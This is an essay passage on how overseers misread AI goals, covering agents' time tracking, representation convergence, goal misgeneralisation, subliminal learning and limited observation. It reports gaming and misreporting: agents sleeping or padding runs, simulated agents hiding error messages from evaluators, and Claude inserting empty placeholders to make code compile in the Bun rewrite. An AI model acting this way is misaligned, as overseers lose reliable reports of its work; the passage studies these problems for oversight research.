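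One of Fable's runs shows what working without a clock can look like. Fable was asked to spend 75 seconds on a hard question, but it thought for ten minutes before it first checked the time. It then noted that it was pacing itself against a 1.25-minute window, and answered at 15 minutes. On another question, it had its answer after about 20 seconds and kept checking the clock until the 75 seconds were over.

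The researchers also asked agents how long a finished run had taken. With the full record of the session available, Sol's answers were typically wrong by a factor of 1.07. After the researchers removed timestamps and other clues about time, the factor rose to 5.4 for Sol and to about 2.6 for Fable and Astra. Most of the error for Sol and Astra came from short exam questions. The agents had apparently relied on the record to tell how much time had passed. Their forecasts for tasks they had not yet started were mostly too high.

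### Reluctance, diligence and hard bargaining

On one open-ended programming task, Fable stopped after 61 minutes, although the prompt specified 150. A manager would suspect reluctance in an employee who did this, but Fable's other runs make that explanation less likely. When asked to work 16 times longer, Fable ran about 8.5 times longer on benchmarks where there is always more to improve or build, and only about 1.6 times longer on the rest. If it disliked work, it should have cut corners most on the tasks that never end. Its behavior more or less fits an agent that stops when it considers the job done, although this doesn't explain why it stopped at 61 minutes.

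The opposite error is to mistake an agent's waiting for diligence. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko could classify the transcripts of 158 Astra runs. In 14 of them, the agent seemed to finish the task and then ran a command that made it sleep. In another 74, it went back over earlier work, which may or may not have been useful. Anyone who saw only the running times might think Astra had worked hard throughout. Seeing the scores wouldn't necessarily correct this impression, because for nearly two thirds of tasks each agent scored the same on the longest request as on the shortest.

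Ofengenden and Andriushchenko point out that stopping early or sleeping is not evidence that an agent is evading its monitors. The instruction gives an agent a reason to sleep, since an agent with nothing left to do can fill the requested time only by waiting or finding more work.

These cases only partly support the argument about misreading. The overseer misjudges the agent's effort or willingness, which is less serious than misjudging its deeper goals, and can usually find the sleep command in the log. Fable and Astra also both had access to a clock. They therefore differed less in what they could detect than in how much weight they gave it, much as some dragonfly species choose pools by polarised light and others by colour.

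A negotiation study by Sehgal and colleagues (2026) separates the two kinds of time more clearly. Their agents closed deals when the limit was a number of turns, but did worse when it was a deadline on the clock. An agent can count the turns in a conversation, but the conversation doesn't show how many seconds have passed. An agent that misses the deadline might look to the other side as if it were holding out for a better price. Its success under turn limits suggests that it was willing to settle but lost track of the time.

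Agents that start out unable to follow clock time may find a way to do so. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite a public investigation of agents, believed to come from internal OpenAI runs, that used an outside signal to find out when their runs would end. An overseer who assumes that agents can't follow clock time would misread an agent that can.

### The speed gap between people and AI

In *Slow Motion Videos as AI Risk Intuition Pumps* (2022), the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch recommended using slow-motion film of people to convey what a large difference in processing speed would mean. Electronic circuits switch far faster than nerve cells fire, so a future AI system might do a great deal of thinking between one human movement and the next. People would then be almost as easy for it to plan around as statues.

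This argument is about working speed. It doesn't depend on felt duration, although the film makes it easy to imagine the system growing bored as it watches people. It doesn't depend on fast detection either, since a system that received one video frame a second would miss most of a handshake but could still think at length between frames. The planning horizon is also separate, because a system can react very quickly and look only one step ahead.

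Even in working speed, the gap between present agents and people is uneven. An agent that starts a one-hour test has to wait an hour for the result, as a person would. The gap is largest when the agent is only producing text. Suppose it writes 100 tokens (about 75 words) a second and an overseer reads 240 words a minute. The overseer would need nearly 19 hours to read what the agent wrote in one hour. Replaying the log more slowly wouldn't reduce the amount to read, and slowing a recording of an action can change how deliberate the action looks.

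## Whether different inputs lead to different concepts and goals

An AI system that receives tokens might still form much the same concepts as people, just as bats and people can both detect a wall. The second premise of the argument, that a system's goals come to be about the things its grain picks out, therefore requires both that unusual inputs produce unusual concepts and that those concepts affect the system's goals. Researchers have tested the first claim much more than the second, mostly by comparing representations, which are the lists of numbers that a network computes for each input.

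### The case for convergence

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for universality. It argues that photographs and sentences are both partial views of the same world, so as networks improve, those trained on photographs and those trained on text should come to represent that world in the same way. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

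The numbers in two networks' representations don't correspond one to one, so Huh and colleagues compared neighbours instead. They took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that an image model represented most similarly. They did the same for its caption with a language model, and counted how many neighbours the two lists had in common:

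alignment = neighbours on both lists ÷ 10, averaged over all the pictures

A score of 1 would mean that every neighbour matched between the models, and chance alone would give about 0.01. Language models that predicted text better scored higher, though the highest score was only 0.16. Huh and colleagues leave open whether that counts as strong agreement. They also compared 78 image models and found that the more capable ones resembled each other more. Even models trained only on text arranged colours much as people perceive them.

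Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect different networks to converge on similar representations. Fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few. Larger networks are more likely to find the best one. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, which makes them less likely to arrive at different ones.

They support this with a proof about an idealised world. Some networks learn by judging which things occur close together, and the best similarity score for that task is:

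similarity(a, b) = log [ P(a given b) ÷ P(a) ] + a constant

P(a) is how often a occurs overall, and P(a given b) is how often it occurs near b. If forks appear in 1% of scenes but in 20% of scenes with a knife, the ratio of P(fork given knife) to P(fork) is 20. Networks trained on photographs and on sentences would both find this ratio if every event had exactly one photograph and one sentence. But a real sentence can fit many photographs, and Huh and colleagues accept that models can't fully converge if their inputs contain different information. A belief in free speech, for example, is easy to state in writing but hard to show in a picture.

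John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a related idea in 2021, the natural abstraction hypothesis. It starts from the observation that most details of a thing make no difference far away from it. The exact positions of the molecules in a balloon soon stop mattering to anything outside, but the temperature and pressure of the gas still matter. Any system that needs to predict what the balloon will do has a reason to track temperature and pressure, whatever its senses. Wentworth hypothesizes that everyday concepts such as "tree" are summaries of the same kind, and that many kinds of mind would arrive at them. If so, an overseer could expect a capable AI system to have concepts for most of the things people care about.

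Chess provides some of the best evidence for this view. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned the game by playing against itself, without training on human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could still accurately recover many human chess concepts from its network.

### Shared constraints as another explanation

Bosch and colleagues accept that networks often agree, but explain it differently. According to their Umwelt Representation Hypothesis, two systems agree to the extent that their inputs, tasks and construction overlap. They argue that image models resemble human brains because people took the photographs, chose the categories and based part of the networks' design on human vision. They want researchers to test networks that have less in common with humans, such as ones that learn from smells or echoes.

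If universality is right, differences between systems should shrink as the systems improve, and any that remain should be errors with no regular pattern. If Bosch and colleagues are right, capable systems should continue to differ in regular ways, and systems with similar inputs and tasks should agree with one another. Bosch and colleagues cite the texture bias of image classifiers as an example of a regular difference.

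Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested whether the agreement that Huh and colleagues found would hold in a much larger collection of pictures. In a small collection, two models may give a photograph of a car the same nearest neighbour because there is only one other car. In a large one, the image model's nearest neighbour can be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make. When the collection grew from about a thousand pictures to 15 million, the alignment score between image and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of image models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in large collections. Image and language models still agreed on broad categories, since their score held steady when the researchers counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours instead of the nearest ten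 items.

Universality doesn't explain this result well, because the differences don't look like errors. Koepke and colleagues also used photographs from 1,000 categories and compared how models ordered the items within each category by similarity. Language models from different families produced almost the same orderings, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. More detailed captions brought language models closer to image models, but the improvement stopped once captions reached 100 to 250 words.

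*Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg et al., 2026) shows how such differences arise. In one example, a language model gave two sets of captions describing a small bird on a branch a similarity of 0.97, where 1 is the maximum, while an image model gave the corresponding photographs −0.06. Gideoni and colleagues expect such gaps to persist in larger models because the gaps come from the data. They also tested analogies, such as king is to queen as man is to woman. Text models had the right answer among their top ten more than 75% of the time, and image models less than 45%. Part of that difference is to be expected, since some relations, such as the one between Paris and France, are hard to photograph.

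However, some newer evidence supports universality. Koepke and colleagues had found that recent language models no longer moved closer to image models as they improved on tests of reasoning and knowledge. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* that the trend returned when they used careful, informative captions. Across 21 language models, alignment with image models correlated at 0.66 with scores on a test of general knowledge, but did not correlate significantly with scores in mathematics. The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis doesn't obviously explain this, because the better language models also learned from text, so their type of input was no closer to that of image models. But Herbst and colleagues also found that image and language models agreed much less with each other than with models of their own kind.

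All these scores depend on how researchers measure agreement. In *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026), a small sentence model with 22 million parameters aligned better with image models than any of the language models with 7 billion. After the researchers corrected for the quirks of individual captions, it fell behind one family of language models on one dataset. Some other measures compare the whole arrangement of a network's representations, and they can give larger networks higher scores even when those networks don't agree more. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrected for this. According to Koepke and colleagues, most of the evidence for convergence on those measures then disappeared, but agreement about which items are neighbours remained.

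Another problem with the Umwelt Representation Hypothesis is that people can attribute almost any agreement between systems to some shared constraint afterwards. For instance, AlphaZero might have learned human chess concepts because it plays on the same board and by the same rules as people. In a proper test, researchers would specify the constraints first and then predict which systems will agree.

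I would expect an AI system to have a concept of dogs, but not necessarily to find the same dogs similar as people do.

Most of the evidence so far, though, compares networks with each other. The largest differences are between text-only and image-only models, while frontier models receive both text and images, as people do.

### Models that learn from human text

Language models are a special case because people wrote the text they learn from. In *The Other Mind*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) looked for a human-like concept of time in 12 models. They asked each model to rate the similarity of every pair of years between 1525 and 2524 from 0 to 1, about a million ratings. The larger models distinguished most sharply between years close to the present and treated distant years as more alike.

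Human perception of many quantities follows a similar rule, the Weber–Fechner law, by which a difference of a given size seems smaller as the quantities grow. Li and colleagues adapted the rule to years by measuring how far each year is from 2025. For two years on the same side of 2025, the formula is:

distance(i, j) = | log |2025 − i| − log |2025 − j| |

By this formula, 2005 and 2015 are about 14 times as far apart as 1815 and 1825. The formula predicted most models' ratings better than formulas based on the size of the numbers or on how many digits differed. Li and colleagues chose 2025 as the reference year themselves, but a separate analysis found fairly clear reference years between 2010 and 2024 in five models.

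The models probably picked up this pattern from their training text. Li and colleagues used separate models to measure how close the years are in meaning, and found a similarly uneven structure. So a model that can't tell how long a command took to run can still have a human-like picture of history. Li and colleagues warn that models might also develop ways of thinking that people can't intuitively understand, but this experiment is evidence of similarity between models and people.

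Agreement is weaker on matters that people know through their bodies. In the fabric experiment by Zhong and colleagues, participants felt that the system's 362 guesses didn't closely match what they had touched. In *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment*, Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash questions that more than 500 people had already answered about 347 pictures.

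The models' average beauty ratings rose and fell with people's but were about 1.3 to 1.4 points higher on a nine-point scale. In both people's and models' answers, beauty was associated with joy and admiration. People also tended to report more sensation in the upper abdomen when they found a picture more beautiful. Most of the models' answers lacked this link, and in them beauty was instead associated with less sensation in the hands and feet.

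The models have no abdomen, so they can't answer such questions from experience. Abe and colleagues suggest that people may write too little about these sensations, or that post-training may have distorted the answers. Newer models might do better. Asking these models only which pictures were beautiful would not have revealed the difference.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

If an AI system has concepts that people lack, people may be able to learn them. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested this in chess in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. The researchers searched for simple patterns in the network's internal activity that were consistently at least as strong along the continuation it chose as along worse ones, or consistently no stronger. They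 treated each pattern as a candidate concept.

The researchers filtered the candidate concepts in two stages. First, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that didn't already know a concept, trained it on positions that illustrated the concept, and checked whether it then chose better moves in new positions. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because these fitted human games too well to count as new.

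Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the experiment. Each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
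|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they improved from 25% to 47%. Their scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to a different square, where it provoked an enemy pawn into advancing, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the black king, so the detour, which might look wasted, made it worthwhile for AlphaZero to give up its queen a few moves later.

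The experiment suggests that people can learn at least some unfamiliar concepts from an AI system. It was small, and no comparison group studied unrelated AlphaZero games, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to look for strange moves in general. The filters also favoured concepts that were easy to teach. The students were among the best players in the world, while an overseer may have much less expertise in what an AI system is doing.

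Schut and colleagues also had trouble putting the concepts into words. The grandmasters learned them from examples, so an overseer might similarly learn to predict a system's choices without being able to name the concept behind them.

### From concepts to goals

An AI can have unfamiliar concepts and still pursue a familiar goal. AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts, for example, all served the goal of winning at chess. People can also share a concept but have different goals, as when a forger and a detective both know what makes a signature convincing.

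Concepts might still affect which goal a system learns when several goals fit its training. In goal misgeneralisation, a system remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its developers didn't intend. The standard example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), is an agent trained on the video game CoinRun. The agent had to avoid enemies and obstacles, and got a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent often missed it and ran to the end of the level.

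Counting coins alone would have hidden the problem. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent still got the coin in 59.13% of levels where the coin was placed randomly. But a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the small difference might only mean that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

More varied training largely solves the problem in this game. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents learned to find coins anywhere in a level after training with coins scattered across the last fifth of it.

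The CoinRun experiments show that a system can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, but people can easily understand both goals. To support the second premise, a system would have to learn a goal based on some feature that people don't notice or have no concept for. Its perceptual grain could make that more likely. Suppose developers reward a robot for fetching ripe fruit, and its vision relies mainly on texture. It might learn to fetch anything with the right texture, including some rotten fruit. This is conjecture, and the CoinRun experiments don't test it.

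Other experiments show that a preference can pass between models through data that looks meaningless to people. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. In the procedure described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything besides numbers and train a "student" model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often answers "cat". *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the general result in one of the models Cloud and colleagues used.

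Cloud and colleagues found that the effect largely requires the teacher and student to be made from the same base model. Later results mostly agree. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student with the same base as its teacher became better at counting letters after training on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. A student with a different base scored 9.5%, about the same as a control student's 9.3%. But a shared base isn't always necessary. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), researchers trained two students on a million number lists from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57–80% of its answers, and a Llama student did so in a few percent, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training.

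Two models could represent the world in much the same way and still respond differently to the same training, because their internal connections differ in detail. Universality could therefore hold even though lists that affect one model strongly hardly affect another.

The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared in open-weight models when they trained all of a model's connections instead of a small add-on. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before the user's message. One student trained with Qwen's usual system prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with that prompt and 12.9% without any system prompt. Before training, it mentioned them in 8.9%.

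These experiments show that reading the training data may not reveal a model's preferences. An overseer could discover these preferences by asking the model about its favourite animals, but might miss them by leaving out the system prompt. The experiments don't show that models acquire goals based on unfamiliar concepts, because the preferences were for cats and wolves, which people understand.

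## When different goals look the same to an observer

People can fail to identify a goal that they understand, because a different goal would have led to all the behavior they have seen. The American philosopher W. V. Quine described a similar problem with the meanings of words in *Word and Object* (1960). He imagined a linguist studying an unknown language without a dictionary or interpreter. A rabbit runs past, a local speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit".

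*Gavagai again* (Williams, 2008) sets out Quine's claim that a word we translate as "rabbit" could just as well apply to temporal slices of rabbits, or to undetached rabbit parts, with little effect on which sentences are true. A temporal slice is a rabbit as it exists for a moment, which is a finer division in time. An undetached part, such as a leg still on the rabbit, is a finer division in space. But wherever there is a rabbit there are also rabbit slices and rabbit parts, so anyone who points at one also points at the others.

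Asking the speaker doesn't settle it either. The question "Is this the same rabbit as that?" would help, but the linguist would first have to translate "the same". According to the encyclopedia entry *Quine Willard van Orman*, the local sentence might instead mean "Does this rabbit stage belong to the same series as that one?" The speaker would answer yes to either question on the same occasions.

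Quine concluded that there is no fact of the matter about how such a word divides up the world. Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor, among others, have offered counterexamples. An overseer of an AI system doesn't need to settle that dispute, because if two goals lead to the same choices in every possible situation, it makes no practical difference which of them the system has. The problem is goals that lead to the same choices in every situation the overseer has checked but to different choices elsewhere. For example, a tick that seeks blood and a tick that seeks warm liquid would act the same in the wild but differently in a laboratory.

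### Finding the cause and the scale

Donald Davidson, who developed Quine's ideas, thought interpreters should start from the things that cause people to say what they say. He held that our earliest and simplest sentences, including "Gavagai", get their content from whatever in the world causes us to hold them true (quoted in Verheggen, 2018, *Davidson's Semantic Externalism*). He used the term "triangulation" for the full arrangement, in which two creatures respond to the same thing in the world and also to each other's responses (quoted in James, *Triangulating Triangulation*).

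To work out what a speaker means, an interpreter needs to know what the speaker believes, and vice versa. Davidson's solution was the principle of charity. As Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, the interpreter assumes that the speaker's beliefs are mostly true by the interpreter's own standards, and uses that assumption to work out what the speaker means.

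This works well for the linguist and the speaker, who can both see the rabbit. But someone watching mayflies lay eggs on a dry road can't see the polarised light that attracts them, and charity then makes things worse. An observer who assumes that the mayflies are right about what is underneath them will conclude that they like roads. (Davidson was writing about people who speak a language, so this stretches his principle further than he did.)

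His account also gives some reason for optimism, because it starts from things in the world rather than sensations. Researchers could work out what the mayflies were responding to without being able to see it themselves.

Minai (2025) is more pessimistic in *Bounded Alignment*. Minai expects future AI agents with general intelligence to differ so much from people in their abilities and possible states that the two will usually lack a shared framework for agreeing on values, just as people and animals lack one. This is a position paper with no experiments to support that claim. Models that learn from human text already share a good deal with people, so the comparison with animals probably overstates how much these models differ from people.

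It may seem that an overseer who can't tell two goals apart should simply look more closely. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave a good reason to doubt this. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, describes the Game of Life, which runs on a grid of square cells that are each on or off. At every tick, each cell follows the same rule:

- If exactly two of its eight neighbours are on, it stays as it is.
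- If exactly three are on, it turns on, or stays on.
- Otherwise it turns off, or stays off.

Anyone who applies this rule can predict every cell perfectly. Some groups of cells behave like objects. A "glider", made of five cells, keeps returning to its original shape a little further along the grid. In principle, someone could build a general-purpose computer out of gliders and similar patterns. One estimate puts a self-reproducing version at about 10 trillion cells, which would fill a screen three kilometres across if each cell were a millimetre wide.

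Such a computer could play chess. An observer who followed its individual cells would predict each one correctly but might never notice the game. Another observer, who guessed that it was playing chess, could predict what it would do next by thinking of a good move, instead of calculating trillions of cells over a few hundred thousand ticks.

An overseer who perceives less detail than an AI system isn't always at a disadvantage. Knowing that a coding agent is trying to fix a bug may help predict its next hour better than studying its tokens, however closely. Dennett mentions the philosopher William Wimsatt's observation that an insect-eating bird tracks individual insects, while an anteater averages over an area full of ants. Knowing the position of each ant would help little in predicting where the anteater goes next.

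However, someone has to think of the right description first. Dennett suggests that creatures with other sense organs or interests might easily perceive patterns that people can't. His example of a picture made of 900 black and white dots shows that presentation matters too. The picture may contain five obvious bars, but if someone writes the same dots as a string of hexadecimal digits, a human reader no longer sees the bars, even though the string contains all the same information.

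Dennett raises a possibility that should worry an overseer more. Two people, Brown and Jones, each have a theory of what a woman called Ella believes and wants. Both theories predict her behaviour well, and each man dismisses his failed predictions as noise. Yet the theories sometimes disagree, perhaps over a matter of life and death. Dennett thinks both could remain equally good over the long run, and that no deeper fact would make one of them the true account of her mind. Even if there is such a fact, an overseer couldn't tell from a good record on everyday predictions which of two such theories to trust in a rare and serious case.

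Inferring another mind's goals doesn't require knowing what it feels. Thomas Nagel argued in "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" (1974) that we can't learn what it is like to be a bat from physical facts about bats. But if a bat turns whenever a moth turns, an observer can work out that it is after the moth. Conversely, a person may know exactly how hunger feels to a friend and not know what the friend wants for dinner. Davidson, in *Externalisms*, likewise rejects the idea that all knowledge of the world rests on private items such as sense data.

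### What the overseer gets to see

The same problem has a simple formal version. Let h be the full history of an episode, meaning everything the system did and everything that happened around it. The overseer sees f(h), where f is an observation map. If the overseer reads only a program's final code, f discards the commands the agent ran along the way. The summary of a model's reasoning that a Codex user sees is another example of f(h).

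Two goals are indistinguishable through f if the best behaviour for each produces the same distribution over f(h):

P(f(h) when the system acts best for goal A) = P(f(h) when it acts best for goal B)

The definition uses distributions because chance affects what happens. Suppose the best behaviour for goal A gives the overseer a success report in 90% of runs, and the best behaviour for goal B gives one in 70%. The overseer couldn't tell from a single report which goal the system has, but could tell from a few hundred runs. If both figures were 90% and nothing else in the reports differed, the overseer couldn't tell even after a million runs.

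The overseer then has to either change f to see something new or change the situation so that the two goals lead to visibly different behaviour. Without one of these changes, observing for longer or more carefully won't distinguish the goals.

Real systems don't always act in the best way for their goals, and their mistakes can sometimes help an overseer tell those goals apart. An agent that wants a working program may make different mistakes from one that wants a success message. But mistakes also add ambiguity, because the overseer has to decide which actions were mistakes.

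### Inferring goals from behaviour

Machine learning researchers met this problem with the roles reversed, when they tried to have machines work out what people want. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program watches someone act and infers the reward they are pursuing. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that the answer is never unique, even for a program that sees everything. If every outcome is worth zero, every way of behaving is equally good, so complete indifference fits any behaviour.

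Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that allowing for human error makes it harder to infer people's goals from their behaviour. The same behaviour fits a person who pursues a goal competently and a person who wants the exact opposite and gets everything wrong. The second description is implausible, but the behaviour doesn't rule it out, and Armstrong and Mindermann argued that preferring simple explanations doesn't reliably rule it out either. A program that infers goals from behaviour therefore needs assumptions about how people turn goals into actions.

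Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, added the observation map. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a person compares two pieces of an AI system's behaviour and training then favours the kind that the person prefers. The usual model of the person's choices is:

chance of preferring A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (value of A − value of B)))

Here β measures how reliably the evaluator chooses the better option. If β is 1 and the evaluator prefers A to B in 88% of comparisons, then A is worth about 2 points more than B. If the evaluator sees everything and follows this model, enough comparisons determine the value of every history, apart from a constant that is added to them all and doesn't affect which behaviour is best.

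Lang and colleagues studied what happens when the evaluator sees only part of what happened. In one example, an agent has to install two pieces of software, and a person judges it by reading a log. The agent can add an option to its command that discards error messages. If an installation then fails, the log contains nothing about it, so the person can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never attempted the installation.

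Some made-up numbers show the effect. Say the evaluator counts a visible failure as −5, a hidden failure as −6 and an installation that the agent skipped as 0. On seeing an empty log, the evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure:

0.1 × (−6) + 0.9 × 0 = −0.6

The hidden failure is really worth −6, but the evaluator scores it at −0.6, much better than the −5 for an honest failure. Successful installations look the same with or without the option, so training will favour an agent that hides its errors until the evaluator puts the chance of a hidden failure above 5/6, or about 83%. Lang and colleagues trained simulated agents on their own version of the task, and the agents' behaviour switched where the theory predicted.

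Lang and colleagues call this fault deceptive inflation. The agent can also make the opposite mistake, overjustification, by giving up something valuable to make its good work visible. They compare this to a doctoral student who spends the whole of a weekly one-hour meeting telling an adviser what happened last week. The adviser is better informed, but they have no time left to discuss what to do next. Lang and colleagues proved that if training on partial views favours behaviour that isn't truly best over behaviour that is, the favoured behaviour must show at least one of these faults, provided the evaluator's view doesn't involve chance.

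Knowing exactly what the evaluator believes would often help developers, but some ambiguity can remain. Suppose the evaluator sees a log of a successful installation and thinks it equally likely that the agent had error messages on or off. The evaluator values a success at 10 with messages on and 6 with messages off, and so scores the log at 8. An evaluator with the values 6 and 10, or 0 and 16, would give the same feedback. A learning system could therefore settle on the wrong pair of values and conclude that hiding errors is desirable. In four small tests by Lang and colleagues, training that accounted for what the evaluator could see led to the best behaviour in three, and ordinary training did so in none.

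In this research the machine tries to learn what the person wants, but the results also bear on how well people can read a machine. Training can reward an agent for a clean log instead of a correct installation, and an overseer who sees only the log can't tell which one the agent is pursuing. In that case, the overseer's limited view helps cause the misreading and also hides it.

In a follow-up paper, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) distinguish between being unable to see all of an AI's behavior and being unable to judge it. For example, an evaluator may see all of a long mathematical proof but be unable to follow it. Lang and Forré also discuss an early experiment in which people watching video of a simulated robot hand sometimes gave the system credit for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of it. If developers had known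 that these people believed the hand had grasped the ball, they could have assigned the credit to grasping.

Lang and Forré describe an evaluator's beliefs as a list of features, each present to some degree. For example, an evaluator might care whether the hand is holding the ball and whether it is near the ball. If the evaluator believes that both are true in every video, the scores show only how much the evaluator values the two together. One video of a hand that is clearly near the ball but not holding it would show the value of nearness, and subtracting that from the combined value would give the value of holding. More generally, they prove that the ambiguity disappears if scaling and adding the evaluator's beliefs about the available observations can reproduce the true features of every history.

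That result requires developers to know which features the evaluator thinks in. Lang and Forré admit that nobody has a list of these features, and they suggest using large AI models to approximate one. An overseer trying to read an AI system's goals would have an extra difficulty, because the system might think in relevant features that no person uses.

### Averages, snapshots and a charge for switching

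Time alone can make two quite different goals indistinguishable. Imagine a controller that keeps a chamber at 20 degrees, and another that switches its chamber between 10 and 30 degrees 20 times a second, spending equal time at each. (Building the second would be hard, but that doesn't matter here.) The overseer has a display that shows the average temperature over each second. For the switching controller, the average is:

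(10 + 30) ÷ 2 = 20

Both displays show a constant 20 degrees, so the overseer will probably say that both controllers aim for a steady temperature, even though one of them never lets the chamber stay at 20 degrees.

Suppose the overseer charges each controller 0.01 credits every time the temperature switches. The steady controller pays nothing, while the other pays 0.20 credits a second, or 720 an hour, even though their displays look the same.

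The charge can also show why the controller was switching. If it only wanted an average of 20 degrees, it should stop, because holding the chamber steady gives the same average for free. If it values the switching itself, it should continue until the price gets too high. If it stops when the price reaches 0.05 credits per switch, twenty switches a second would cost 1 credit, so the switching was worth about 1 credit a second to it. It might also switch less often to save credits. At one switch a second, timed to match the display, the readings would go 10, 30, 10, 30, and the overseer could see the switching directly. Researchers similarly measure how much something matters to an animal by how hard the animal will work to get it.

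This trick works only if the controller takes the charge into account. A controller that ignores all costs would look as if it valued switching above everything else. The overseer also has to think of charging for switches. If both controllers used the same amount of electricity, for example, a charge for electricity wouldn't distinguish between them.

Averaging hides a fast pattern. Taking snapshots can replace it with a slow one that isn't there. Suppose a wheel with one painted spoke turns 10.1 times a second, and a camera takes 10 pictures a second. Between pictures the wheel makes 1.01 turns. In each new picture, the spoke is therefore only a hundredth of a turn further on, and it takes 100 pictures to go all the way round:

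100 pictures ÷ 10 pictures per second = 10 seconds

The wheel appears to turn once every ten seconds. At 9.9 turns a second it would seem to turn slowly backwards, and at exactly 10 it would seem to stand still. The same effect makes wagon wheels look wrong in old films.

Someone who saw only the pictures might look for a cause that repeats every ten seconds, and wouldn't find one. A faster camera would fix the problem if it took more than twice as many pictures per second as the wheel makes turns. So would taking the pictures at irregular intervals. Charging for each turn would also reveal the difference here, because the real wheel would cost 101 times as much to run as the apparent one.

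### Half a million lines in 11 days

Overseers of real AI systems often have a complete record and too little time to read it. In May 2026, the engineer Jarred Sumner used Anthropic's Claude to translate Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, reports that the original had 535,496 lines of code, not counting comments, and that the job took 11 days with one engineer in charge. That is about 49,000 lines a day, or roughly 100 lines a minute for someone reading eight hours a day without a break. The final change added just over a million lines, so reading all of the result would have meant going nearly twice as fast. At the busiest times, about 64 copies of Claude were working at once. (Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner.)

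Sumner read a lot of the code but relied mainly on other checks. At least two other copies of Claude reviewed each piece of work. They saw the change without the reasoning behind it, and were told to look for reasons it was wrong. Bun also had a large set of tests, written in a language that the translation didn't affect. These tests made almost 1.4 million separate checks on one version of Linux.

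One episode during the project shows how different aims can produce the same observations. Sumner asked for all the parts of the program to compile, meaning the Rust compiler should accept them without errors. Claude began putting empty placeholders in place of functions that caused errors. An overseer who watched only the error count would have seen it fall, just as if Claude were translating the functions properly. Claude was also adding suspiciously long comments to explain its workarounds, so Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. The behaviour stopped within a few hours.

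The translation passed every test before Sumner merged it, but it introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For instance, a check in the Zig version also added a file to a list. The matching Rust check is left out of the version that users receive, along with the step that adds the file. A person comparing the two lines could easily miss this. These were ordinary bugs, with no sign of a hidden goal, but they show that a reader can miss important differences in behavior even with both texts available.

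The Bun project also supports a strong reply to worries about speed. A digital record doesn't vanish like a bird in flight. People can slow it down, search it, run tests on it and give it to other AI systems to read. Faster logging would expose the switching controller, and a better camera would expose the wheel. If the only problem is that events happen too quickly, and a full record exists, then the problem seems mostly solvable. (Slowing down a recording brings a bias of its own, because it can make an action look more deliberate.)

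But replaying a log slowly can't restore what it left out, such as the error message that the agent discarded in the installation example. Searching the log requires some idea of what to look for, and tests cover only the situations someone thought of. People also review the log only after the event, which is too late if the agent has already done something irreversible.

AI reviewers help with most of this. They can read everything and may notice patterns that a person wouldn't. The overseer then has to judge the reviewer's report instead of the original record, which is much easier when the report identifies a bug that a person can check, but less so when it describes a pattern that has no name. Lang and colleagues note that learning from what a model knows involves translating its concepts into human ones. A reviewer built from the same model as the agent may also overlook the same things.

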